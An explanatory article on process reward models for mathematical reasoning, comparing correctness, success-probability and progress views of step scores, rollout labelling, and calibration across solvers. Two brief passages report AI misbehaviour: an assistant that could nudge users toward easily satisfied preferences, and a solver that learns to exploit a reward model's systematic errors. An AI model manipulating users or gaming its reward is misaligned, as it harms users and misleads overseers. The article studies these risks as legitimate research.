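# Scoring intermediate reasoning steps: absolute rewards, relative comparisons and differences between models

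## What a step score is and why one number may not fit every model

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a worked solution. The solutions usually come from a large language model, which generates text piece by piece and can write out its reasoning on a mathematics problem before giving the answer. Engineers use step scores to pick the best of several solutions, to steer a solution while the model is still writing it, and to train the model to write better ones. Researchers disagree about what the score should measure. One difficulty is that a step that helps one model finish the problem may help another much less, and a PRM usually has no information about which model will continue the solution.

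### Steps, solvers and rewards

A step is one unit of a worked solution, and the boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, split mathematical solutions at each new line, while *FunPRM* (2026), which deals with computer code, treats each function as a step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give an average solution length of 7.1 steps in one common test set for process reward models (PRMs) and 13.4 in another.

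Many steps are lines of argument, such as "3x = 12, so x = 4", which are true or false. Others are sub-questions, smaller questions that a model poses and answers on the way to answering the main one. A sub-question can be useful or useless, but not true or false, and its usefulness may depend on the abilities of the model that has to answer it.

The solver is the model that writes the steps and must continue from them. Technical papers call it the policy. The prefix is the problem plus all steps written so far. Language models choose words partly at random, so a solver can start from the same prefix many times and finish differently. A rollout is one such completion, sampled to see whether it reaches the right answer.

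An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and is typically 1 if that answer matches the known correct answer and 0 if it does not. When the correct answer is unknown, an outcome reward model can predict this reward from the complete solution. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats such a model as a trivial process reward model (PRM) in which the whole solution is a single step.

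### Three uses of step scores

In best-of-N, the solver writes N complete solutions to a problem and the PRM scores their steps. A rule then turns each solution's step scores into one number, and the solution with the highest number is chosen. *FunPRM* uses the average. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also tries the lowest step score and the last step's score. These rules can choose different solutions because good steps can make up for a bad one in an average, but not when only the lowest score counts.

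Beam search uses the PRM earlier. The solver proposes several next steps for each of a few partial solutions, the PRM scores the results, and only the best-scored ones go on to the next round. In one setting of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search holds four partial solutions and the solver extends each in twelve ways, so the PRM ranks 48 candidates per round and the search drops 44. Scoring mistakes are harmful here because the solver never finishes a dropped partial solution. Liu and colleagues found that best-of-N usually beat search with two older families of PRMs, and that search did better with two stronger families.

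Reinforcement learning uses step scores to train the solver itself. The solver writes solutions and receives rewards, and training makes highly rewarded text more likely. With an outcome reward alone, a thirteen-step solution receives one number, which does not show which steps deserved it. A PRM can reward every step. Zheng and colleagues describe an early example, Math-Shepherd, in which researchers automatically scored the steps of mathematical solutions and used the scores as rewards in training.

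### Success probability and progress

The success probability of a prefix is the share of a particular solver's rollouts from that prefix that end in the right answer. Let s be a prefix, a the next step and M the solver. Then

Q(s, a; M) = the probability that M reaches the right answer when it continues from s followed by a.

Papers in this field call this quantity a value or a Q-value. Its exact size is unknown in practice, but anyone who can run the solver can estimate it as K/N, where K is the number of successful rollouts out of N. These counts can also serve as training labels for a PRM. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses training data with 16 rollouts per prefix.

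Progress is the change in success probability that a step brings about. To measure it one needs a reference model R, whose chances before and after the step provide the two numbers:

progress(s, a; R) = Q(s, a; R) − V(s; R).

Here V(s; R) is the success probability of R from the prefix before the step, averaged over the next steps that R might write. The reference model, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, may be the solver or another model. They call the difference the advantage, after the standard term in reinforcement learning. The two measures differ when a step merely restates the problem. A capable reference model may succeed nine times in ten after the restatement, but if its success rate was the same before, the step has made no progress.

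*AgentPRM* (2025) applies the same two ideas to agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Each step is an action, and the paper calls the probability of reaching the goal "promise".

### One prefix, two sub-questions, three solvers

The following example and its numbers are invented. The problem is to count the ways of paying 50 cents with coins of 5, 10 and 20 cents. After the same prefix, a solver can continue with either of two sub-questions. Sub-question A sets up an equation that the numbers of coins must satisfy. Sub-question B uses a short program to list the possible cases.

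Solver S is strong at both kinds of work, and Solver W is weaker at both. Solver C writes reliable programs but often makes mistakes in algebra. Each table entry gives the solver's probability of success after the sub-question in the column heading.

| Solver | After A (equation) | After B (program) | Better for this solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| W | 0.55 | 0.17 | A |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |
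| Average of the three | 0.58 | 0.42 | A |

S and W are both more likely to succeed after A, although W's chances are lower in each column. This is a level disagreement, where two solvers rank the steps the same way but have different probabilities of success from them. S and C have an order disagreement, where two solvers rank the same steps differently, so S should continue with A and C should continue with B.

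Suppose a PRM must give A and B one score each, to be used for all three solvers. If its training data held equally many labels from S, W and C, without identifying the solver, the scores with the smallest mean squared error would be the averages, 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. These scores don't describe any of the three solvers. An engineer who relied on B's score would expect a right answer about once in every 2.4 attempts, but W needs about six.

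The averages also put A first. That is right for S and W, since a solver's overall chances don't affect the comparison between two steps. But choosing A lowers C's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.30. Lowering both scores could make them fit W better, but no adjustment that keeps A above B can make them fit C.

The averages also depend on which solvers supplied the labels, not just on the sub-questions. With enough solvers like C, B would have the higher average, even though neither A nor B had changed.

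Progress also depends on the choice of model. Suppose that each solver, left to itself, would always pick either A or B, each half the time. The success probability before the choice is then 0.75 for S and 0.40 for C, so the progress from sub-question A is +0.15 with S as the reference model and −0.10 with C. A progress score, like a success probability, is therefore incomplete unless it names the model used to compute it.

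### What the reward model receives

A typical PRM receives the problem and the steps, but not the identity of the solver. In the general form that Zheng and colleagues give for a PRM that outputs a number directly, the score is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the problem and the partial solution. Li and colleagues likewise define the quantity they want to predict as the probability of a right final answer given the problem and the steps so far. Their definition omits the solver, even though every estimate of that probability relies on rollouts written by a particular model.

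Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, include the solver in their definition of success probability. They point out that the chance of success depends on which model is solving the problem, but the PRM does not take this as an input. In one experiment, they used a published PRM's scores to decide how many solutions each of six solvers should sample per problem, up to a limit of 64. The solvers' first-attempt accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-level problems, ranged from 23 to 80 percent, but the PRM's original scores led to the same budget for all six, about one solution per problem on average.

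The budget was so small because the PRM's scores were too high, and it was the same for every solver because the PRM set it from the problem alone. After Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM on success rates measured by rollouts, the budgets ranged from 23 to 64 percent of the limit, and the weakest solver got the largest.

The steps a solver has already written may give clues to its ability. A clumsy derivation suggests a weak solver. But these clues can be limited, particularly early in a solution. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *V0* that an earlier method of inferring ability from generated text may work poorly when different solvers write similar prefixes. In the invented example, the prefix is identical for S, W and C, so it cannot be used to tell their abilities apart.

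*V0* is unusual in using the same value model for different solvers. The model receives a record of problems that the solver has attempted, each marked as a success or failure, and predicts how likely the solver is to succeed on a new problem. A new solver therefore needs a new record rather than a newly trained model. However, the method makes predictions only at the initial problem, not at the later prefixes where a PRM has to score steps.

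A PRM trained on one model's solutions may also misjudge another model's steps because they are written differently from its training data, regardless of that model's chances of solving the problem. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for some of their results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where search guided by either of the two older PRM families did worse than a majority vote among sampled answers. Such results are evidence that scores transfer poorly between solvers, but they do not establish that the same steps would rank differently for different solvers, because the PRM may have misjudged the steps due to their writing style.

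Some PRMs do transfer between models. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, trained a PRM on scores derived from the internal signals of one strong model and applied it unchanged to five other solvers. These solvers differed considerably in ability, with one solving about 9 percent of MATH500 unaided and another about 21 percent. The PRM picked out the lowest-scoring step in each solution, and the solver rewrote everything from that step on. In all 30 combinations of six test sets and five solvers, this PRM did at least as well as two rival PRMs, with average gains of 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points over the better rival. However, the procedure only requires finding the weakest step within a single solution, so a PRM whose scores were all too high for a given solver could still identify the right step.

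### Four views of what a step score should record

On the correctness view, the score should record whether the step is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the task of a PRM this way. On the success-probability view, the score should record how likely a particular solver is to reach the right answer after the step. On the comparison view, it should record which of several steps is better, usually after the same prefix, and one step's score need not mean anything by itself. On the progress view, it should record how much the step raises or lowers a chosen reference model's probability of success.

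## The view that a step score should record correctness

On the correctness view, a step should score high if it is correct given the problem and the steps before it. Formal proofs are the clearest example. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) includes a short proof about arbitrary statements A and B. Line 1 assumes A, line 2 assumes B, line 3 repeats A and cites line 1, and line 4 uses lines 2 and 3 to conclude that B implies A. A reader can check line 4 from the lines above it without knowing who will write the next line.

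The same holds for ordinary mathematical claims. In the coin problem, "one 20-cent coin and three 10-cent coins make 50 cents" is true whether S, W or C continues the solution. The correctness label is the same for all three, so a PRM does not need information about the solver.

Correctness scores also let people check the reasoning, not just the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of teaching, where a student needs correct steps as well as a correct answer. Software can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but a faulty solution that ends in the right answer gets through. They also argue, on AI safety grounds, that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on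 its own merits, later changes in their preferences do not alter the reward for that action, so training does not favour actions that cause such changes.

### How people label steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected human labels for model solutions to grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. Every step before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. A major mistake was either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo before it could reach the right answer. The second criterion concerns what can follow a step, but only whether the right answer can still be reached without undoing it, not how likely a particular solver is to get there.

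The study compared a model trained to imitate written solutions with one trained on final answers alone. The two gave wrong final answers about equally often, on 22.3 and 23.5 percent of problems. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4 percent of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8 percent of the second's. These figures are rough, since the 19.8 percent would be 7.9 if both raters had to see an error and 31.7 if one rater was enough.

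After the researchers removed unreliable annotators, raters agreed on the first wrong step in the training data 92 percent of the time. For solutions with right answers, they agreed 87 percent of the time on whether all the reasoning was correct, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues suggest that mistakes are subtler when the final answer is right. If so, human judgements of correctness are least dependable for these solutions, where they are most needed because checking the final answer can't reveal a mistake in the reasoning.

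Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied the approach to competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4. Labellers knew the right answer but saw no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route, and in the main phase they stopped at the first wrong step. For labelling, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from their current PRM, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. More recently, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used a fifth of a deduplicated version of PRM800K for its main experiments.

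The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on these labels picked a right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem. They also trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, and the models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. The large PRM produced the step labels for the second experiment because human labels would have cost too much.

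### The neutral label

Labellers for PRM800K could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. Under their instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative. The positive label therefore combines correctness with usefulness. In one solution in the dataset, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The labeller marked the first step, which restates the task, as neutral. The third step wrongly equates 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller marked it negative.

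Labellers could also mark ambiguous steps as neutral, such as a valid but poor suggestion. Lightman and colleagues kept this label separate so they could decide later how to count it. The decision hardly affected accuracy when choosing among finished solutions. When each solution's score was the product of its step scores, counting neutral steps as positive gave 78.2 percent and counting them as negative gave 77.4. When it was the lowest step score, the results were 77.6 and 77.8.

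Neutral steps caused more trouble while a solution was still in progress. In an early phase of the labelling, people rated several candidate steps at a time, and the solution continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress toward the answer.

### Labels from rollouts, model judges and their agreement

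Human labels are expensive. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, compares human labels with two kinds of automatic label. For rollout labels, a solver completes the solution eight times from each step, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the known answer. For model-judge labels, a language model reads the solution and decides whether each step is correct. The team applied both automatic methods to the same 860,000 samples and took the human labels from PRM800K.

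The resulting PRMs were tested on ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection. In ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on faultless ones, so a PRM can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything. In best-of-8, the PRM chooses one of eight solutions, and only the correctness of that solution's final answer counts.

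| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders, although the best-of-8 results are close and all fall below the 66.2 percent achieved by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions in which the solver reaches the right answer through wrong steps. A PRM that rejects such a solution has found a real error, but this does not improve its best-of-8 score. They checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found errors in a substantial share, which was larger for harder problems.

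Which labels worked best also depended on the difficulty of the problems. On grade-school problems, rollout labels led to the best F1 score, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, rollout labels led to a score of only 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels and 36.1 for the judge's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rollout labels' weakness to their dependence on the solver, which may recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one.

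Rollouts and the judge can be compared more directly because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, so their better results may partly reflect the choice of material. ProcessBench also uses human judgements of correctness as its standard, so the results show which labels best train a PRM to recognise correct steps, but not whether a step score should record correctness.

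Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40 percent of the 860,000 samples passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, built with the same filter, reached an F1 score of 73.5. In best-of-8 it scored 67.6 percent, ahead of the majority vote.

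In another experiment, after the filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million, yes-or-no labels did much better than labels that recorded the share of successful rollouts. This fits the correctness view, under which a correct step should not get a label of 0.4 just because the solver usually fails after it. Results also got worse as the researchers required more successes out of eight before calling a step correct. A likely reason is that a lenient rule depends less on the solver's strength, because even a weak solver may succeed once in eight attempts.

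The kind of label also affects how to combine step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given correct steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Success probabilities don't multiply this way, because each one already covers the rest of the solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the lowest score worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

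A model judge makes mistakes too, and running it several times can remove some of them. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model verify each solution 16 times without giving it the right answer. They took a majority vote on every step, then kept one verification whose verdicts all matched the majority. A PRM trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 using labels from a single verification and 66.4 using labels from a single verification by a model given the right answer. Having the verifier criticise and revise its own first attempt helped less than step-by-step voting.

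Voting works well against random slips, but it can't correct an error that the verifier makes nearly every time, because all 16 verifications come from the same model. The score is also lower than the filtered Qwen PRM's 73.5, but that PRM's rollout labels required known answers, and the method of Rahman and colleagues doesn't need them. Formal tools may eventually avoid shared mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that uses such tools in place of human labels to train step verifiers.

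### Correct steps that do not help

A solver could earn a perfect correctness score by repeatedly restating the problem. Labelling rules can prevent this by requiring more than correctness. *VersaPRM* (2025) reserves its top label, "good", for steps that are correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and insightful. A correct but redundant step is only "OK". A step that leads nowhere can still count as insightful if it was a logical thing to try. This rule is meant to judge usefulness by what a sensible reader would consider worth attempting, without reference to any solver.

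Such a judgement is still too coarse for choosing between several sensible steps. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, argue that a PRM trained on correctness can tell right steps from wrong ones but may not recognise which partial solution is most likely to succeed. They trained one model to produce two scores and ranked partial solutions by

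f = g + βh,

where g measures the correctness of the steps so far, h estimates the solver's probability of success, and β sets the weight of h. A model judge supplied the correctness labels. In beam search on MATH500, the combined score did 3.8 percentage points better than a PRM that scored correctness alone. The gain suggests that correctness leaves out something that matters for search, and the term that supplies it depends on the solver.

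Sub-questions are even harder to score for correctness, because they are neither true nor false. In the coin problem, a labeller can check the answers to A (the equation) and B (the program), but if both answers are correct, the labels give no reason to prefer either sub-question. A labeller could reject some sub-questions, such as one about the weight of the coins, without considering the solver, because they would help no one. But to choose between A and B, the labeller has to judge which is more useful, and that depends on the solver.

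Agents' actions raise the same difficulty. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of an individual action is often unclear, so researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. This estimate depends on which agent takes the later actions.

### Wrong steps that help, and right answers from bad reasoning

Setlur and colleagues object more directly to the correctness view, arguing that a solver may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer, and that step rewards should help improve the final result. A process reward model (PRM) that penalizes every such step could discourage exploration. They propose rewarding progress instead.

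Part of this objection concerns how a solver words its attempts, since a correctness score need not penalize a guess that is presented as a guess. One solution in Lightman and colleagues looks for an odd number t between 0 and 23 such that t(t + 2) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. The solver tries a value that fails, then finds t = 4, rejects it because it is even, and eventually reaches 17. It asserts nothing false along the way, and the PRM accepted every step.

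Labeling a solution only up to its first error gives the solver no credit for noticing the error and repairing it. In *VersaPRM*, a step that corrects an earlier mistake can still be "good", but the mistaken step itself gets a low score, even if the solver would not have found the solution without it.

Defenders of correctness can reply that scoring steps only on usefulness may reward bad reasoning that happens to succeed. Uesato and colleagues give an example from their model trained only on final answers. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly works out six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets 12. Because 12 is the right answer, a reward based on the final answer gives the solution full credit.

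However, the same study shows that signals from final answers do not always encourage bad reasoning. When the researchers trained a solver with a reward model that had learned only from final answers, 5.5 percent of the solver's solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 12.4 percent when they rewarded the final answer directly. The reward model's scores matched human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it just 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers.

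A correctness score is also only a partial safeguard once it becomes a training reward. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that PRMs learn from imperfect labels, and that a solver can learn to exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better.

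## The view that a step score should record a model's chance of success

On the success-probability view, the score after a step should be the share of a particular solver's attempts that would reach the right answer from there. Anyone with the final answer and access to the solver can estimate this share without paying people to judge each line. The method works for sub-questions as well as claims, because the solver can continue from either and a researcher can count the right answers. It also works for actions in text environments, where *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) scores an action by the agent's probability of eventually succeeding after it.

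A success probability is also useful for deciding how much effort to spend. If the solver has a 90 percent chance of succeeding from the current prefix, one or two attempts will usually be enough. If the chance is 5 percent, it may need dozens of attempts, or it may be better to go back a few steps or call a stronger model. A correctness label isn't enough to make this decision, because a weak solver may have made no mistakes so far and still be likely to fail.

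### From solutions to labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, turned the idea into a labelling procedure for mathematical solutions. They took it from Monte Carlo tree search, a method in which a program can judge a position in a game by playing on from it. The procedure has four stages:

1. Models write complete solutions to problems with known answers. Here a 7-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model each wrote 15 solutions per problem, and the researchers removed duplicates.
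2. The researchers cut each solution after every step, so a solution with six steps yields six prefixes.
3. A model called the completer continues each prefix N times. The completer was LLemma-7B, and N was 8.
4. A program compares the final answers with the known one and counts the successes, K.

The count can become a soft label, K/N, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one rollout succeeded and 0 otherwise. With three successes out of eight, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these fit the usual training set-up for language models. They used about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 for the harder MATH set.

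The resulting PRM was useful both for choosing solutions and for training solvers. When it chose among 256 solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter solver, it got 44.5 percent of MATH500 right, compared with 39.4 percent for a majority vote and 40.4 percent for an outcome reward model. As a training reward, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the MATH test set from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3 percent.

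### The error from eight rollouts

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the true success probability is p, the standard error of K/8 is

√(p(1 − p)/8),

which is 0.18 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. A step with a true probability of 0.60 will produce three or fewer successes about 17 percent of the time, and so get a soft label of 0.375 or less. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

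Hard labels lose information in a different way. A step from which the solver succeeds with probability 0.17 gets the label 1 about 77 percent of the time, and a step with probability 0.60 almost always gets it. A PRM trained on these labels will therefore tend to score steps well above the solver's real chance of success.

Bayes' rule shows how uncertain p remains after counting successful rollouts. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the values between 0 and 1, as the prior belief about p. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the belief after K successes in N rollouts is Beta(a + K, b + N − K). For example, if every value of p is equally likely beforehand, which is Beta(1, 1), and five of eight rollouts succeed, there is still a 25 percent chance that p is below one half.

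Li and colleagues built this kind of uncertainty into a PRM called BetaPRM. For each prefix, it predicts a Beta distribution whose mean is the score. The distribution's concentration indicates how reliable the score is, so a user can tell a reliable 0.60 from an unreliable one. BetaPRM is trained to predict distributions that make the observed count likely, but the mean does not have to match K/N exactly.

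Another option is to vary the number of rollouts. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) begin with six rollouts per prefix and group them by length and by the model's confidence in its own text. They then add rollouts to the groups whose success rate is still uncertain, up to 32 in total.

### Labels that depend on the solver

More rollouts reduce the sampling error, but they measure only the chance of success of the model that generated them. In *Math-Shepherd*, a 7-billion-parameter completer produced the labels, while the PRM ranked solutions from solvers with up to 70 billion parameters. This could work because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. The same scores would have had no clear basis as estimates of the larger solvers' chances of success.

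Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let L be the solver that produced the labels, M the solver now in use and r the PRM's score. Then

r − Q(s, a; M) = [r − Q(s, a; L)] + [Q(s, a; L) − Q(s, a; M)].

The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting the labelling solver's chance of success, which more data or better training can reduce. The second is the difference between the two solvers' chances of success, which remains even if the first is zero. If L succeeds with probability 0.60 after a step and M with probability 0.17, a perfect prediction for L is 0.43 too high for M.

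Qiao and colleagues looked for both errors in a PRM for problems with images. With the solver used for labelling, the PRM's errors on familiar kinds of problem centred on zero. With a smaller solver, which ran 16 rollouts per prefix, the scores were too high on average, even on familiar problems. The bias was larger on an unfamiliar set, but the PRM's own errors may have contributed to it there.

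The proposed remedy uses several reward predictors. It gives more weight to those that best explain rollout counts on held-out data, then shifts weight towards the predictors with the lowest scores. The shift needs no information about the new solver. This suits a solver weaker than the one that produced the labels, but could make the scores too low for a stronger one.

### Wrong steps that succeed and right steps that fail

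Rollout labels depend on the solver, which is a worse problem for anyone who uses them as evidence of correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it. Like the Qwen team, the paper points out that a wrong step gets a high label if the solver recovers from it, and a correct step gets a low one if the solver later fails.

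A PRM trained on such labels can repeat both errors. One such PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37, and only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted the base-3 number 212 to 23.

Xie and colleagues compared hard rollout labels from seven solvers with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed 61 to 67 percent of the time. Larger solvers did not produce better labels, and the F1 score was 0.70 for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model but 0.55 for a 32-billion-parameter general model. This may be because capable solvers recover from more mistakes.

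In the first stage of their remedy, a language model reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This lowers the labels of wrong steps that had scored high. Right steps with low labels are not helped, because a later failure does not show whether the earlier step was sound.

The second stage therefore uses the PRM's own scores to revise the labels. After a first round of training, the PRM scores every step in the training data. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and the researchers retrain the PRM. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the results for 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on the same 128,000 solutions.

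| Method | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, 14B solver, percent correct | Best-of-8, 3B solver, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5 | 60.4 |
| PRM, corrected rollouts | 44.3 | 74.7 | 63.2 |
| PRM, corrected rollouts and relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote, no PRM | not applicable | 75.8 | 66.3 |

The PRM became much better at finding wrong steps, but when used to choose answers, it only matched majority voting for the larger solver and did worse than majority voting for the smaller one. The second stage also rests on a doubtful assumption. Xie and colleagues argue that, after the first stage, strong disagreement between the PRM and a label usually means the label is wrong. But in their comparison with human labels, about three in ten labels were still wrong after that stage.

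A defender of the success-probability view can also deny that these labels are errors, because a solver that usually recovers from a particular mistake does have a high chance of success after it. Suppose five of eight rollouts succeed, three of them after correcting the step. The remedy stops counting those three as successes, which lowers the label from 5/8 to 2/8. The lower label is closer to a judgement of correctness, but a system deciding how many attempts to make still needs the 5/8.

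### Scores that are too high, and how to correct them

Park and colleagues measured how far PRM scores are from real success rates. Their main test used the Qwen team's filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM and six solvers. The scores were usually too high. On MATH500, overestimates made up at least 70 percent of the squared error for every solver. On 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), they made up at least 96 percent.

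Part of this gap may come from what the PRM learned to predict. The Qwen team trained it on yes-or-no labels for correctness, so it should give a high score to a prefix with no errors even if the solver is likely to fail later. Park and colleagues also found overestimates in the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, whose hard labels count one success in eight as a full success.

To correct the scores, they had each solver write eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set, then generate eight rollouts from every prefix of those solutions. They fine-tuned the PRM on this data by quantile regression to predict the 10, 50 and 90 percent quantiles of the success rate instead of its average. The 10 percent quantile is a cautious estimate, since the true rate should exceed it in about nine cases out of ten.

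An uneven penalty produces these quantiles. For a quantile β, a measured success rate q and a prediction r, the loss is

β · max(0, q − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − q).

When β is 0.1, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size.

The next table gives the expected calibration error before and after this fine-tuning. To compute it, the researchers group similar predictions into bins, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

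| Solver | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | under 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Park and colleagues conclude that PRMs overestimate the chance of success more for weaker solvers and harder problems. This fits the MATH500 results, where the errors were largest for the two Llama models, which solved the fewest problems. For five of the six solvers, the error was also larger on AIME than on MATH500. But within AIME, the error was smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved almost nothing, and largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most. Perhaps the weakest solver's mistakes were obvious enough that the PRM gave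 it low scores, while the stronger solvers' failed attempts looked convincing.

Simpler corrections were less dependable than fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, for example, stretches or compresses all scores by a single rule. Such methods often helped with weak solvers like Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were nearly all too high, but usually failed on AIME. Fine-tuning can correct scores differently for different kinds of problem and for earlier and later steps.

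### From a score to a number of attempts

Park and colleagues use the corrected scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To have a chance of at least C that one attempt succeeds, this must be no more than 1 − C. Solving for N gives

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

With C = 0.95, a score of 0.60 gives 3.27, so the system samples four solutions. If the solver's true probability of success is 0.17, as it is for Solver W after sub-question B in the coin problem, the formula gives 16.08 and the system needs 17. Four attempts would include a right answer only about 53 percent of the time. Making 17 attempts when four would do is less harmful, because it wastes computing time but is very likely to produce a right answer. Park and colleagues therefore put the cautious 10 percent quantile into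 the formula.

In the budget experiment, with C = 0.99, Llama-3.2-1B reached 47.6 percent on MATH500 with the full limit of 64 solutions per problem. It reached 22.8 percent with the uncorrected budgets, which allowed about one attempt per problem, and 46.2 percent with the corrected budgets, which used 64 percent of the limit. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 85.4 to 83.7 percent, but only 23 percent of the limit was used. On average, problems at the hardest of MATH500's five levels received about four times as many attempts as those at the easiest.

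The savings nearly disappeared on AIME, where corrected budgets were 91 to 100 percent of the limit. The formula also covers only the chance that a right solution is among the samples. The PRM must still pick it out, and it can fail even when its scores are fairly accurate. Park and colleagues describe another PRM, ReasonEval, as already somewhat well calibrated, but its picks from 64 R1-Llama-8B solutions were right on 53.0 percent of MATH500, compared with 67.3 percent for a single attempt.

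### Predicting the whole distribution

Quantile regression requires an engineer to choose the quantiles before training, and because the model fits each one separately, its 60 percent quantile can be lower than its 50 percent quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Its model maps PRM scores to measured success rates, using the PRM's internal state as context. For single numbers, this map always keeps the quantiles in order, and a user can read off any quantile without further training.

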